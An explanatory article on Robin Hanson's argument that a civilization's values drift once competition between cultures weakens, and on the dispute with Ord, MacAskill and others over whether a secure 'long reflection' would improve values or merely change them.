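# Cultural drift of values when competition between cultures weakens

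## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Cultural drift is the economist Robin Hanson's term for change in a society's shared values that selection does not correct. Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* (2025) that a culture whose values went badly wrong used to lose out to its neighbours, and its values were lost with it, but that a rich, peaceful civilization without rivals no longer faces that check. Other writers, several of them moral philosophers, think this safety is what people need to improve their values. Some propose that humanity first make itself secure, then spend centuries or longer working out what is worth doing. The dispute is about whether an imagined civilization with no rivals and plenty of time would improve its values or only change them.

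"Values" here means what people in a culture treat as good, right or worth honouring. They include moral norms on matters such as slavery and how many children a couple should have. They also include whom people look up to, such as warriors, saints or company founders.

### How culture evolves

Cultural evolution is change in what a population believes and does as people copy one another and some variants spread more than others. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, give the example of a novice who decides how long to make arrows by copying the average length used by the three hunters who bring home the most game. The next generation does the same with the best hunters of its own time. If one length is best for hunting and everyone learns this way, the community's arrows will under many conditions end up close to that length, even though nobody has thought about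 aerodynamics. The process requires that people differ, that they pass on what they do, and that some variants spread more readily than others. In this example, careless copying and changing luck in the hunt keep producing differences.

Arrows are an easy case because a hunter can see who brings home meat and can change arrows without asking anyone. Many values lack both features. Nobody can tell from a neighbour's life whether their idea of honour is a good one. Many values are also shared norms that conformity holds in place, so one person or household cannot easily depart from them alone. A couple who want six children in a society of two-child families can have them, but their housing, careers and friends' opinions of them will suffer.

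For norms of this kind, much of the trial and error has to happen among whole cultures. In selection between cultures, some cultures grow, win imitators or absorb other cultures, while some shrink or vanish. Hanson worries only about selection at this level. *Our Big Oops* grants that technology, business practice and other things that individuals and firms can vary for themselves are improving at record rates.

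### Four ways a value can change

Family size will serve as an example throughout. In the United States, the total fertility rate, roughly the number of children a woman has over her life, fell below four in the late nineteenth century, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). In a hypothetical society, couples once thought it proper to have six children and now think it proper to have two. At least four processes could have caused this change.

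One is selection. Cultures with small families might invest more in each child, grow richer and attract imitators, until the large-family cultures around them dwindle. Selection could also favor large families. Hanson points out that the Amish and the Haredim, two insular religious groups with large families, have been doubling every twenty years, which is a thirty-two-fold increase in a century. If they keep their children and their norms, large families will become common again even if nobody outside those groups changes their mind.

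Random drift can occur even when neither norm has an advantage. Madsen (2012), in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages*, describes it as a consequence of finite numbers, because people copy some individuals and pass over others by chance. Suppose a village has ten couples, five holding to each norm, and every new couple copies one older couple at random. The expected split in the next generation is still five and five, but the actual split may well be six and four, and the generation after that copies from the new split. Eventually one norm takes over the village, and it could be either. The effect is tiny in a large population. Madsen argues that random drift and selection operate together, although archaeologists often treat them as opposites, and that a small group can therefore lose even a useful skill because of who happens to learn from whom.

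Fashion is change driven by people who seek status by adopting things early and dropping them once they are common. On this account, the two-child family would have spread because it marked a couple as modern and urban. Once everyone had two children, high-status people would switch to a different number, perhaps none or four. In *Beware Moral Fashion* (2024), Hanson observes that a new fashion need only be "not clearly worse" than the old one, and that fashions flourish where people disagree about how to judge quality. Clothes, music and politics are much more subject to fashion than screws and roof trusses.

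Clothing fashions mostly circle within limits set by comfort and cost. Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist whom Hanson quotes, had treated moral fashions similarly, as temporary distortions that a person could cancel by averaging over the views of other eras. Hanson thinks moral fashions behave more like a random walk, in which each step starts where the last one ended. Such a walk can go far from its starting point, and the average of its past positions is no guide to where it ought to be.

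The remaining possibility is persuasion by reasons. People might have moved to smaller families because they weighed what repeated pregnancy did to women's health and freedom and found the case strong. Unlike the other three possibilities, persuasion depends on the quality of the reasons. If the reasons had been bad, people would not have made the change, or would have undone it on finding out. Few people hold all their values in this way. Forethought distinguishes two motives that look alike from outside. One person wants to help the poor and happens to believe that this is best. Another wants to do whatever is best, currently believes that this means helping the poor, and would switch on learning otherwise. Only with the second motive can an argument about what is best change what a person does.

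A change in values usually mixes these processes, and they can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a rising fashion, a lucky variant and a sound argument all look at first like an idea gaining followers. Hanson's "cultural drift" is also broader than random drift. It includes fashion, chance and movement in a predictable direction, above all a return toward inclinations that selection had once suppressed. Evidence that values have moved steadily one way for two centuries would therefore not refute Hanson, though it would count against an explanation based on chance alone.

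### Adaptive values and correct values

An adaptive value is one that helps a culture, or the people in it, to persist and grow. Calling a value adaptive does not imply that it is good. A norm of raiding neighbours and enslaving the survivors may be highly adaptive, while a religious order that forbids its members to have children is at a disadvantage even if they live admirably. Hanson's reason for caring about adaptiveness, whatever else one values, is that lineages with maladaptive values disappear and so can achieve nothing further.

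Correct values are the values that reasons best support, and philosophers understand this in two main ways. On the first view, moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, so an entire civilization could be contented and unanimous but still wrong. On the second, there are no such facts, and the correct values are those people would accept after ideal reflection, with full information, no errors of logic and as much time as they wanted. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord allows for both views in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage reproduced in *Reading List Preview* (2022), he says the goal is to find the true answer to moral questions, if there is one, and otherwise "the answer we would converge to under an ideal process of reflection". If even convergence is impossible, Ord would settle for the best available conciliation among the remaining views.

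The choice of reading affects what it would mean for values to go astray. In a discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy, one reader compared ethics to factoring a very large number, where a person can follow the best available procedure for a hundred years and still miss a factor, because the answer does not depend on the procedure. Another replied that this gets the second reading wrong, since on that reading the outcome of the procedure is the goal, so there is nothing further for it to miss. A real society can still fall short of the second standard, because its members may reflect badly, or hardly at all, and end up with values their better-informed selves would reject. The second reading also allows different people to reflect faultlessly and reach different values, which Forethought considers likely.

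An adaptive value may or may not be correct. Large families help a culture grow, but moral theories disagree about whether they are good. Forethought notes that under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, the shrinking of families has arguably been an enormous loss, because more than a billion people would now live in the United States if American fertility had never dropped below four children per woman. Someone who puts more weight on parents' freedom would see the same history as an improvement.

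### The long reflection

The long reflection is the proposal that humanity should make itself safe and then think for a long time. MacAskill coined the term (Human Progress, *Heinlein's Wager Against Nihilism Toward Moral Discovery*), and Ord gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Precipice*, where it is the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low, then reflects, and then achieves its potential. MacAskill starts from past moral errors. He argues that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making mistakes of similar depth, and it would be rash to spread them across the galaxy before looking for them. In a 2018 interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined ten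 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, a negligible delay for a civilization that may last for billions of years.

Proposed durations for the long reflection range from centuries to millions of years. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, thousands or millions from Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill in a different interview. Replying to Dai in 2026, Ord named thousands of years as the ideal and millions as the upper bound, beyond which delay would begin to forfeit an appreciable share of the future. Ord added that only radical and potentially irreversible steps, such as settling the galaxy or building artificial superintelligence, would have to wait. Critics have doubted, for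 reasons unrelated to drift, that the phases can be separated at all, because reaching security would itself require irreversible decisions about matters like global governance.

Drift matters to the proposal because the long reflection calls for safety and a great deal of time, and Hanson expects values to drift under those conditions. Ten thousand years is about four hundred generations, each of which learns its values from the one before. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* describes the worry as a loss of contact with reality. A tribe that became too self-destructive would fail at hunting, and later, groups that understood the world did better in war, but a protected civilization could go on deliberating with no such pressure on its conclusions. It would then act, irreversibly and on an astronomical scale, on whatever values it happened to hold at the end.

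### The argument in steps

Hanson has made the argument in several forms. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's outline of a talk from 2024, starts with Hanson's claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, then extends it to cultures. Applied to a protected period, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Competition between cultures once corrected shared values: cultures whose values served them badly shrank, vanished or copied their neighbours.
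2. Security removes that correction, because cultures that are safe and rich seldom die, whatever they value.
3. Nothing else corrects shared values strongly enough to take its place.
4. Therefore the shared values of a civilization in a long protected period will wander.

The word "corrected" is ambiguous here, because Hanson claims only that competition kept values adaptive, whereas the long reflection is a search for correct ones. If adaptive values also tend to be correct, a civilization that gives up competition gives up a guide to correct values. If the two are unrelated, competition never was such a guide, losing it does not hinder the search, and the argument depends entirely on premise 3, which concerns whether argument and reflection pull values in any direction. Premise 3 says that no other anchor is strong enough, where an anchor is anything that pulls values back toward a particular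 place when they stray. Candidates include selection, argument, human nature and a goal that people fix in advance.

Most of Hanson's opponents dispute premise 3. Ord denies it, arguing that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over some three thousand years and would continue to do so if humanity removed the traps it could get stuck in. Dai denies it with less confidence, saying that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress and might continue to, but may fail. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), treats the premise as something people could make false by building a "morally exploratory world" in which better norms tend to win out.

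Premise 2 is open to doubt because, even on Hanson's account, differences in fertility still select among cultures. Hanson thinks this selection takes centuries, but that is short compared with a reflection lasting ten thousand years. Forethought adds that patient and altruistic people may save more and have more children, so some selection on values would continue even without competition between cultures.

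Forethought disputes premise 1 because the attitudes that growth and selection favour "might just be wrong", so even where competition worked, it need not have pushed values toward correct ones. But the essay also offers little support for the long reflection, since it describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which people who start with similar views end up further apart the longer they think.

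## Hanson's case that values drift when cultures stop competing

Hanson came to the idea of cultural drift while looking for the causes of falling fertility. In Nothing Human's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he recalls finding about half a dozen cultural trends that all pushed fertility down. He was puzzled that so many customs had gone wrong together, and he came to think that the process that once kept customs working had broken down. Quillette published his main essay on the idea, *Beware Cultural Drift*, in April 2024. *My Culture Posts*, an index on his blog Overcoming Bias, lists more than fifty posts on culture up to February 2025. He still calls the term "cultural drift" tentative.

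### Keeping up with a moving target

Hanson puts more weight on natural selection's role in stopping things from getting worse than on its more familiar role in making them better. He pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each way in which cultures can differ. Points in one region of this space do well, growing and splitting into more points, while points outside it shrink and disappear. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and the points move because each generation copies its elders imperfectly and sometimes changes things on purpose. Nobody needs to know where the region is heading, because if a few cultures happen to lie in its path, they will multiply and replace those that do not.

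Whether the points keep up depends on how many there are, how much better life is inside the region than outside, how fast the region moves and how fast the points wander by themselves. To illustrate why the number of points matters so much, suppose each culture has an independent one per cent chance of being well placed for conditions a century from now. With 100,000 cultures, about a thousand will be well placed. With a hundred, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will be, and with only one, that chance is 99 per cent.

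Hanson compares the four quantities three centuries ago and today.

| Quantity | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of about a thousand people | One or two hundred national cultures, and above them a single world elite culture |
| Selection pressure | Frequent war, famine and pandemic; neighbours replaced a culture that went wrong | Wealth, health and peace; differences in fertility are the main pressure left |
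| Speed of environmental change | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Speed of internal change | Customs shifted too slowly for any one generation to notice | Activists and youth movements change norms on purpose |

Variety has fallen furthest. Empires in 1700 taxed villages and conscripted villagers, but on Hanson's account they cared little how villagers lived. Nation states later forced a common language, schooling and market on them. Over the last century, he thinks, the elites of those nations have merged into one culture. His evidence for this merger is mostly anecdote. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a podcast conversation about the Quillette essay, he describes elite Brazilians who tell him that Brazil is distinctive but that they would fit into any organization anywhere. He also recalls that when Covid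 appeared, governments almost everywhere dropped health experts' usual advice within a month or two and adopted the same new plan. The host, Jim Rutt, objected that China, the Islamic world and the West still differ over religion, government and the roles of men and women. Hanson replied that people he knew had long expected China to use genetic engineering widely to raise children's intelligence, but it had not. He discounts differences in food or entertainment because he thinks fans of Star Trek and fans of Star Wars lead much the same lives and will prosper or fail together.

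Hanson offers Austria after the First World War as a rare modern case of selection pressure, in which defeat suppressed parts of a culture. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested a later and larger case, arguing that modernist art and architecture dominate today because the Nazis, who hated them, lost the Second World War. Two such cases in a century are still few compared with the losses Hanson attributes to the age of villages.

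Only the speed of environmental change has a measured figure behind it, and it has risen about fiftyfold. That figure compares past population growth with present economic growth, which is reasonable if most people in the past lived near subsistence and output rose only as population did. But economic growth is an indirect measure of how much customs need to change. Hanson's own examples are more relevant. Within a few generations, people moved from the country to the city and from factory to professional work.

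Hanson dates the turn in internal change to about 1900, when artists and intellectuals began to look for new values deliberately and secondary schools began to gather young people into groups with their own culture. He says that in surveys he has run, the young win at least three-quarters of cultural conflicts with the old. He thinks this does harm because young reformers don't pick their causes by asking what is making their society less adaptive, but go by other cues, so their choices are close to random with respect to adaptation.

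All four quantities have therefore moved in the direction Hanson fears, and most have changed so much that errors in his estimates hardly matter. His favourite comparison is with a car that stays on the road only if speed, bends, visibility and steering are all good enough, but he has no threshold for cultures, and nobody knows how many of them or how much selection is enough. A reader of Overcoming Bias took the loss of variety as a sign of success, since if 100,000 tribes compete and the bad customs die out, a small number of good cultures should remain. On Hanson's account, those winners would be safe only if the region then stood still. Still, the objection shows something odd about his history. When nations crushed villages, cultures were competing as fiercely as ever, and that competition reduced the variety on which further selection depends.

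### Why technology improves and shared norms do not

Hanson attributes the contrast between technology and shared norms to the scale at which people are free to vary a practice. An engineer can try a new kind of screw alone, but a firm's rules for documenting its work apply to everyone in it, so they can differ only between firms. A market in transplant organs needs a whole country's permission, and Hanson says that only Iran gives it. Other countries might copy Iran's policy if it succeeded spectacularly, but it is only one trial, and by his account bioethicists elsewhere keep meeting to discuss how to end it.

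Merging many small cultures into a large one therefore helps some practices and harms others. An inventor's idea can now reach billions of people, any of whom may try it, so technology gets more trials. But fewer marriage norms get tried, because everyone in the merged culture has to share the same one.

Hanson finds the same pattern in biology and in business. He says most living things descend from species that lived in fragmented habitats such as reefs, rivers and rainforests, where species are small and numerous. He infers that selection among species matters more than selection within them. When Nothing Human's interviewer asked how much more, he said the effect was substantial but that he would have to go back to the papers. In business, he says, industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones, and most improvement in an industry comes from good firms replacing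 bad ones.

Hanson also uses firms to argue that large cultures are hard to control. A firm's culture is about the size of the societies in which humans evolved, so people should be fairly good at managing it. Its bosses can fire almost anyone and stand to make a fortune if they stop the culture from decaying. Yet Rutt, who had twice been brought in to turn a company around, guessed that such attempts succeed about a third of the time, and Hanson suspected that even some of those were successes only by the managers' own account. People are far less used to managing a civilization, and its leaders have weaker powers and less to gain. The one-third figure is two people's guess in conversation, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, it puts the burden of proof on those who think a large culture can be steered.

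The weak point is the assumption that selection on shared norms requires whole communities to grow or die. Another reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that ideas reproduce by passing from mind to mind, and that slavery went out of favour without the death of many slaveholders. Hanson grants part of this in a January 2025 post on the blog, where he says that less successful cultures have copied more successful ones on a large scale in recent centuries, and counts this as selection. He also accepts that activists compete and that most of their proposals lose, but he doubts that the winning ones help the culture as a whole. He allows that past evolution might have given people habits of choosing among activists that happen to serve the group's long-term good, by some mechanism "of which we are now unaware". Without such a mechanism, he thinks, competition among activists cannot substitute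 for competition among cultures.

### How moral fashion works

Hanson's doubts about activists rest on his theory of fashion. People admire those who start a lasting innovation, and also those who start a passing one or join it early. Both groups show that they are clever, perceptive, well informed and influential.

Fashions arise only where merits are disputed, because people dislike admitting that they follow fashion and want to think that what they support is an improvement. They can always find reasons to prefer striped socks, and nobody can prove them wrong, but they can't do this with screws because engineers agree on what a screw has to do. Hanson's best example in *Beware Moral Fashion* of something without fashions is profit. It includes many kinds of revenue and cost, but accountants give every dollar the same weight, though one could imagine a world in which the weight given to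 each kind changed with the season. Moral questions also involve many considerations, but people disagree about how much each should count.

One detail of the theory fits morals badly. Hanson says that fashion favours things that are visible, quick and easy to change, and more a matter of individual than of collective choice. Shared norms are collective by definition, so the theory seems to predict that they should be less subject to fashion than clothes are. Perhaps the fashion is in the opinions people express. A person can quickly and easily adopt a new moral stance in public, and the norm would change later, once enough people had done so. Hanson does not say this, but his theory needs some explanation like it.

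Moral fashion has no obvious limit like those that comfort and cost set for clothes. How much people are willing to sacrifice, and for what, is itself a moral matter, so a moral fashion can shift the limits that would have contained it. A fashion for austerity or martyrdom, for instance, changes how much sacrifice people consider too much.

Graham, whose milder view Hanson was answering, was also alarmed by moral fashion. In *What You Can't Say*, Graham (2004) calls moral fashions arbitrary, invisible to most of the people who hold them and much more dangerous than fashions in dress, since people go to prison for violating them. His account of how they begin differs from Hanson's. He thinks moral fashions are more often created deliberately than clothing fashions, which often start by accident, as when broad-toed shoes spread in the fifteenth century because Charles VIII of France had six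 toes on one foot. A group imposes a taboo when it is strong enough to enforce it but still nervous enough to want it, typically just after gaining the upper hand in a struggle. Ambitious people then adopt the new view to stand out, and many more follow for fear of being different. Fear plays little part in Hanson's account, but it would help explain why a moral fashion can last after there is no more advantage in adopting it early.

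Graham also allows for progress. Where we disagree with past physicists, he says, we are right. He thinks this becomes less true further from the hard sciences, and that many changes on social questions are only fashion. He suggests comparing the present with other times and places. If our society forbids an idea that many others have considered harmless, the prohibition may be a mistake. His example is a Harvard brochure from the early 1990s that advised staff against complimenting a colleague's clothes, a rule he suspects few cultures have shared.

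Hanson objects that averaging over other eras is no guide if morals follow a random walk. This is somewhat unfair to Graham, who compares eras to find candidate ideas and then asks whether each might be true. That can work even for values that have drifted a long way, if people can judge the candidates. So the two men disagree less about how morals change than about whether individual judgment can be trusted. Hanson has no data showing that morals follow a random walk, and one of his readers thought they had been moving in a definite direction, roughly toward utilitarianism.

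### The random walk and the return to old habits

Hanson expects values to change in two ways once selection weakens. One is the random walk, to which fashion and copying errors both contribute. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that modern people inherit their values in a more abstract form than their ancestors did. A child can copy a ritual exactly but has to infer a principle such as fairness from what adults do, and different children will infer different things. These errors would cancel out if everyone learned from many separate examples, but millions of people now learn the same lesson from a few famous films, songs and historical events, and a mistaken inference can spread with these examples.

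The other way is predictable. Hanson thinks that cultural selection once turned foragers into farmers by holding people to a way of life that did not come naturally. Farmers needed more work, self-control and religion than foragers, had more children, and lived with more war and domination. When the pressure eases, people go back to what suits them. He sees this in the modern growth of leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and in the decline of war, religion and fertility. *Culture Drift Predicts Decadence*, on Overcoming Bias, adds the decline of slavery to the trends that the thesis can help explain. Many people would count the end of slavery and the spread of democracy among the clearest moral gains. Hanson's thesis explains them as a return to what suits people, rather than as a result of people recognizing that they were good, though it does not deny that they were.

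In the same post, Hanson predicts decadence, meaning norms that increasingly tolerate laziness, short-sightedness and pleasure. He argues that selfish and short-sighted options are the easiest to notice. Babies are selfish and live in the present, and adults have to train them out of it. The head of a division in a firm easily finds ways to make the division look good by harming other divisions, the customers or the firm's future, and needs someone above to prevent it. Culture restrains such behavior with norms about particular situations, and when situations change quickly, those norms go out of date before anyone has worked out replacements.

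Overcoming Bias' *Wealth, Reason Weaken Culture* proposes a mechanism for this drift. Some human behaviour comes mainly from genes, such as hunger, lust and the reluctance to make an effort. Other behaviour comes mainly from culture, which usually supports it with stated reasons. Those reasons only had to sound plausible, and many are confused or false. A society that encourages a lot of abstract argument will therefore weaken its culture but not its genetic inclinations, which never depended on arguments. Hanson suggests ancient Greece as an earlier case. The claim is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on reflection, because it makes reasoning one of the causes of the drift.

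Another of Hanson's explanations conflicts with these. In the Overcoming Bias post *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, he suggests that humans evolved to judge their rank by their wealth, and that modern people, who are rich by any ancient standard, all behave as if they had high rank. Kings and priests used to define morals for whole communities, and now everyone feels entitled to do so. This could explain why there are so many activists. But the post also says that high-status people discount the future less, which implies that people should become more patient, while the decadence thesis predicts that they become less so. The accounts also disagree about dominance. The return to forager habits is supposed to reduce it, but *Wealth, Reason Weaken Culture* lists it among the animal urges that should grow stronger. Because several of his mechanisms predict opposite changes, Hanson can explain most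 trends after the fact, so his success in explaining any one of them, such as the growth of leisure, is weak evidence for the whole theory.

Some readers have objected that steady movement in one direction should not be called drift, since biologists use the word for change that has no direction. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the decadence post described selection at a lower level, in which whatever benefits individuals or factions spreads through a culture and harms it. Hanson answered that drift can have a direction in ordinary English, and that if selection was holding a position against other tendencies, those tendencies will take over when selection stops.

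This is a fair point about wording, but the two kinds of change have different consequences over a long protected period. After ten thousand years of a random walk, values could be almost anywhere. A return to human nature would stop once people got back to what suits them, so human nature would limit how far values move, though perhaps only weakly. Hanson's evidence for steady trends supports a return to human nature, but his most alarming conclusions, about morals without limits, depend on a random walk.

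### The sixteen causes

For *Why Modernist Value Changes?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson listed sixteen causes of modern value change, polled people on which are most important, and asked six language models to rank them. He calls ten of the causes pushes, which only make people more willing to give up old values, and six pulls, which also suggest what the new values should be. The scores are from the polls and have a maximum of 100.

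| Cause | Kind | Score | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | Push | 100 | People came to doubt the supernatural beliefs bound up with old values |
| Rationality | Push | 85 | People grew more confident of choosing values by analysis |
| Adaptiveness | Pull | 82 | Old values seemed worse at making societies win |
| Fashion | Push | 44 | Elites visibly changed their values and others kept up |
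| Generality | Push | 43 | Old norms seemed tied to circumstances that had passed |
| Innovation | Push | 39 | Success with technology raised hopes of similar success with values |
| Reliability | Push | 37 | Authorities who had been wrong about facts lost trust on values |
| Suffering | Pull | 25 | Old values seemed to cause more suffering |
| Variety | Push | 24 | People learned of foreign and past cultures |
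| Psychology | Pull | 18 | New views of the mind clashed with strict enforcement |
| Happiness | Pull | 16 | Old values seemed worse at making people happy |
| Ugliness | Push | 10 | Pride, laziness or prejudice seemed to explain old norms |
| Alignment | Push | 8 | Old values seemed to serve the class that taught them |
| Origins | Push | 4 | People learned how accidental the origins of old values were |
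| Honesty | Pull | 0 | Old values seemed less honest about what people feel |
| Authenticity | Pull | 0 | Old values seemed at odds with natural feelings |

Hanson notes that the pushes have 2.8 times the total score of the pulls. Much of that difference comes from there being more pushes. The average push scores 39 and the average pull about 24, a ratio of roughly 1.7. A different list would also have changed the figures. Honesty and authenticity, for example, are so close that they may have split their support. Hanson says that polls of historians would have been better but that he could not afford them. The answers from language models, including ChatGPT o3, differed strongly from the poll results on the pushes and were closer to them on the pulls. Even full agreement would have meant little, since the models learned from what people have written on the subject. The exercise measures which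 explanations people find plausible, and these could be quite different from the actual causes of a change that took centuries.

Hanson still bases a historical account on the scores. In his account, traditional authorities lost status to people who reasoned and innovated. These people did not agree on what should replace the old values, but some societies were obviously winning, and the rest of the world copied whatever it thought had made them win. Meanwhile, values within the winning societies moved slowly toward less suffering, looser enforcement and more natural feeling. He thinks people then mistakenly credited technological progress to reason, when it owed more to the enormous number of trials. As a result, they trusted reason to choose norms too, even though there had been hardly any trials of norms.

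This account only partly matches Hanson's earlier writing. *Beware Moral Fashion* attributed most of the change to fashion, which he now ranks fourth, far behind rationality. He also calls the copying of winners the clearest cause of an overall direction in the world's cultural change. Such copying is a form of selection between cultures that continued well into the modern period, and it could fade only once everyone had copied the same model and had no others to learn from.

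### From whose standpoint is drift bad?

Hanson asks his audience to look at their culture from outside. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* attempts this and does not find a problem. It argues that in a healthy evolutionary system, cultures that adapt badly die out and others replace them, so selection would be working as it should even if insular religious groups became dominant. The losses Hanson mentions, such as liberal attitudes and innovation, are, it says, losses only to people who already share the present culture's values. It questions why anyone needs a theory of cultural evolution to say that it would be sad if that culture disappeared.

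Hanson accepted most of this in his reply. His point was that we value things about our culture that a very different successor would discard, just as Romans who liked their civilization had reason to prevent a Christian one from replacing it. He meant the outside view to make people notice the threat. When a reader of Overcoming Bias objected that nobody can stand outside all values to judge them, Hanson answered, "You ARE biological. We all are", and repeated that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything.

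Given these replies, the argument still works as a warning. Someone who cares about open inquiry, which Hanson says he prizes above anything else in the present culture, has a reason to worry if that culture cannot last. But the replies do not show that drift makes values worse in any sense other than making a culture less likely to last. A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asked what would follow if drift were good, and observed that people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land. Hanson's theory offers a way to judge whether such a change helps a culture persist, but not whether the people of 1500 were right to be horrified.

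Sympathetic readers have seen the same difficulty. In Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview, Hanson's interviewer accepts that modern culture is badly maladapted but finds something circular in Hanson's alarm. Hanson wants to protect parts of that culture from natural selection, yet he says its resistance to natural selection is killing it. In the interview, Hanson had suggested a way round this: choose the few things one cares about most and attach them to something adaptive enough to carry them. That is coherent, but it means picking favourites from within a culture, as his critics said he was doing.

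### Can people see the mistake and correct it?

The most natural objection is that cultural change differs from mutation because people can notice that a norm is doing harm and change it. When a reader raised this on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that he would love rationalism to fix the problem, "but that has never happened before to my knowledge".

Hanson answers two common defences of modern value change. The first is that new circumstances call for new values. Contraception gives a society less need to worry about chastity, and people who grow richer can reasonably save less and enjoy themselves more. When a reader argued this way, Hanson replied that the change feels reasonable because it is natural, but that this does not make it adaptive. Evolution may well have equipped people to adjust their values to their surroundings, and he accepts that some modern changes are of this kind.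 But such a response can misfire in surroundings it did not evolve for, as he thinks it does when people mistake wealth for high status.

The second defence is that people have learned something. Rutt offered the acceptance of homosexuality as an example. Hardly anyone was openly gay in his youth, but he later had gay colleagues, and he and others came to see that the old hostility had no basis. Hanson replied that earlier societies had tolerated homosexuality, so the facts were not new. He also argued more generally that people have deep goals, such as raising a family, and more particular ones that serve them, such as marrying young. Selection acts on what people do, so it has tested the particular goals much more directly than the deep ones. When reformers use a deep goal to overturn a particular one, the new practice may be perfectly logical, but selection has never tested it.

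Neither reply is decisive. A fact that was familiar in one society can be a discovery in another, and Rutt's generation did learn something about people it had previously known only by reputation. The argument about goals shows that selection gives a reform no support, but it leaves open whether anything else does. Hanson himself accepts some uses of foresight. When people first had to decide how to treat nuclear weapons, they had no experience of them, and they reasoned from the goal of staying alive that they should not set them off. He thinks this kind of reasoning can go well on average because it extends a well-tested goal to a new case, but he distrusts foresight when people use it to justify abandoning a norm that has survived.

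Other readers have offered examples of correction. One, who follows shifts in public sentiment for a living, cited the spread of working from home and the reaction against proposals to defund the police, which in this reader's view left policing better balanced than before. Both changes took only a few years, and people could see the results for themselves. The norms that worry Hanson do their damage over generations, and people may never trace that damage to its cause. A better test is a shared norm that people gave up because of an argument, before it had harmed their own society. Philosophers often offer the abolition of slavery as an example. Hanson replies that when he looks for the new argument that supposedly changed people's minds, he rarely finds one that people had not known for a long time.

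## The case that values improve in a secure civilization

Toby Ord sees moral progress in the history that worries Hanson. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) admits that it can be hard to tell from one year to the next whether things are getting better. But he thinks the direction is clear over centuries, with less persecution and intolerance, more personal freedom and more political equality. He thinks even the most progressive countries still have far to go, and notes that people began to worry about the treatment of animals only after industry had harmed them severely. If humanity survives, he argues, later generations can continue what earlier reformers began, with more knowledge and wealth and a better ability to cooperate.

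Extinction would end that effort, which is one reason Ord puts security first. Another, in passages of *The Precipice* quoted in Hanson's critical 2021 post *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, is that people usually manage risk by trial and error, which fails when they may not survive the first error to learn from it. Ord is similarly cautious about choices that could fix much of the future, such as redesigning human biology. He wants people to be reasonably confident of their broad aims before making each one.

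In his 2026 replies to Wei Dai under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord predicts that progress would continue once humanity had removed the traps. As support, he points out how difficult the past three thousand years were, when few people had the ability and freedom to think about such questions, and those few were often out of touch with one another. Given long enough, he concludes, "we should get there". He would not organize the process much, because philosophy had no formal structure over those three thousand years and he thinks imposing one could make it easier to get stuck.

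This inference rests on a single case, which differs from the proposed future in the respect Hanson cares about, because cultures were competing for nearly all of those three thousand years. The thinkers and reformers lived in societies that could lose wars or starve, and we can't tell from the record alone how much of the progress depended on that pressure. Anyone who expects the progress to continue in a world without rivals needs some grounds for thinking that people reason or behave better when they are safe.

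### MacAskill's hopes for convergence

MacAskill's early case for the long reflection depended more on moral uncertainty than on history. In interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill recommended that a society unsure of what is right first acquire things that look good on almost any moral view, such as intelligence, knowledge of the facts, empathy and time. He said it should not commit to one moral theory, or even to one method of choosing among theories. He hoped that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would then converge on the correct view, if there is one. If they didn't, he said, he would become more doubtful that a correct view exists.

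Drift makes such agreement hard to interpret. In the village of ten couples who copy one another at random, everyone ends up with the same norm even though nobody has learned anything. If a civilization agreed after ten thousand years of discussion, its members might have found the truth, or they might have copied one another until they agreed, and they could feel equally confident in either case. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, has a different doubt about leaving hard questions to our descendants. Gloor thinks this works well if careful altruists who are willing to change course control the future, but in that case they will already have averted most bad futures. Gloor worries more that events will pass a point of no return before such people have any control.

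In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says more about how better values might win. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* picks out three of his proposals: free speech, so that better ideas can spread; fairly free migration, so that people can leave unattractive societies; and charter cities, which could try out different cultural, economic and political arrangements. Together these amount to peaceful selection between cultures, in which societies shrink because people leave rather than because neighbours conquer them. MacAskill is closer to Hanson here than Ord is, since he wants to deliberately preserve variety and selection. But he does not think that having more children or a faster-growing economy makes a society morally superior. Migration is an imperfect replacement for those tests, because people move to places that are good for residents, and those places may benefit residents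 by harming animals or later generations.

By 2025 MacAskill had become doubtful that the historical record supports much optimism. *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay he co-wrote, points out that people judge the past by values they got from it, so history naturally seems to have been heading towards those values. Modern values might also have been less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. And much recent moral agreement may come from pressure to conform, since groups with unusual morals have more trouble trading and are more likely to get into conflicts.

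Another argument in the essay applies even if the progress was real. Societies became less cruel to many groups because those groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens and people who do not yet exist can't do this. A process that has worked well for three thousand years could therefore stop working before it corrects the remaining errors, which is a problem for Ord's expectation that it will succeed given enough time.

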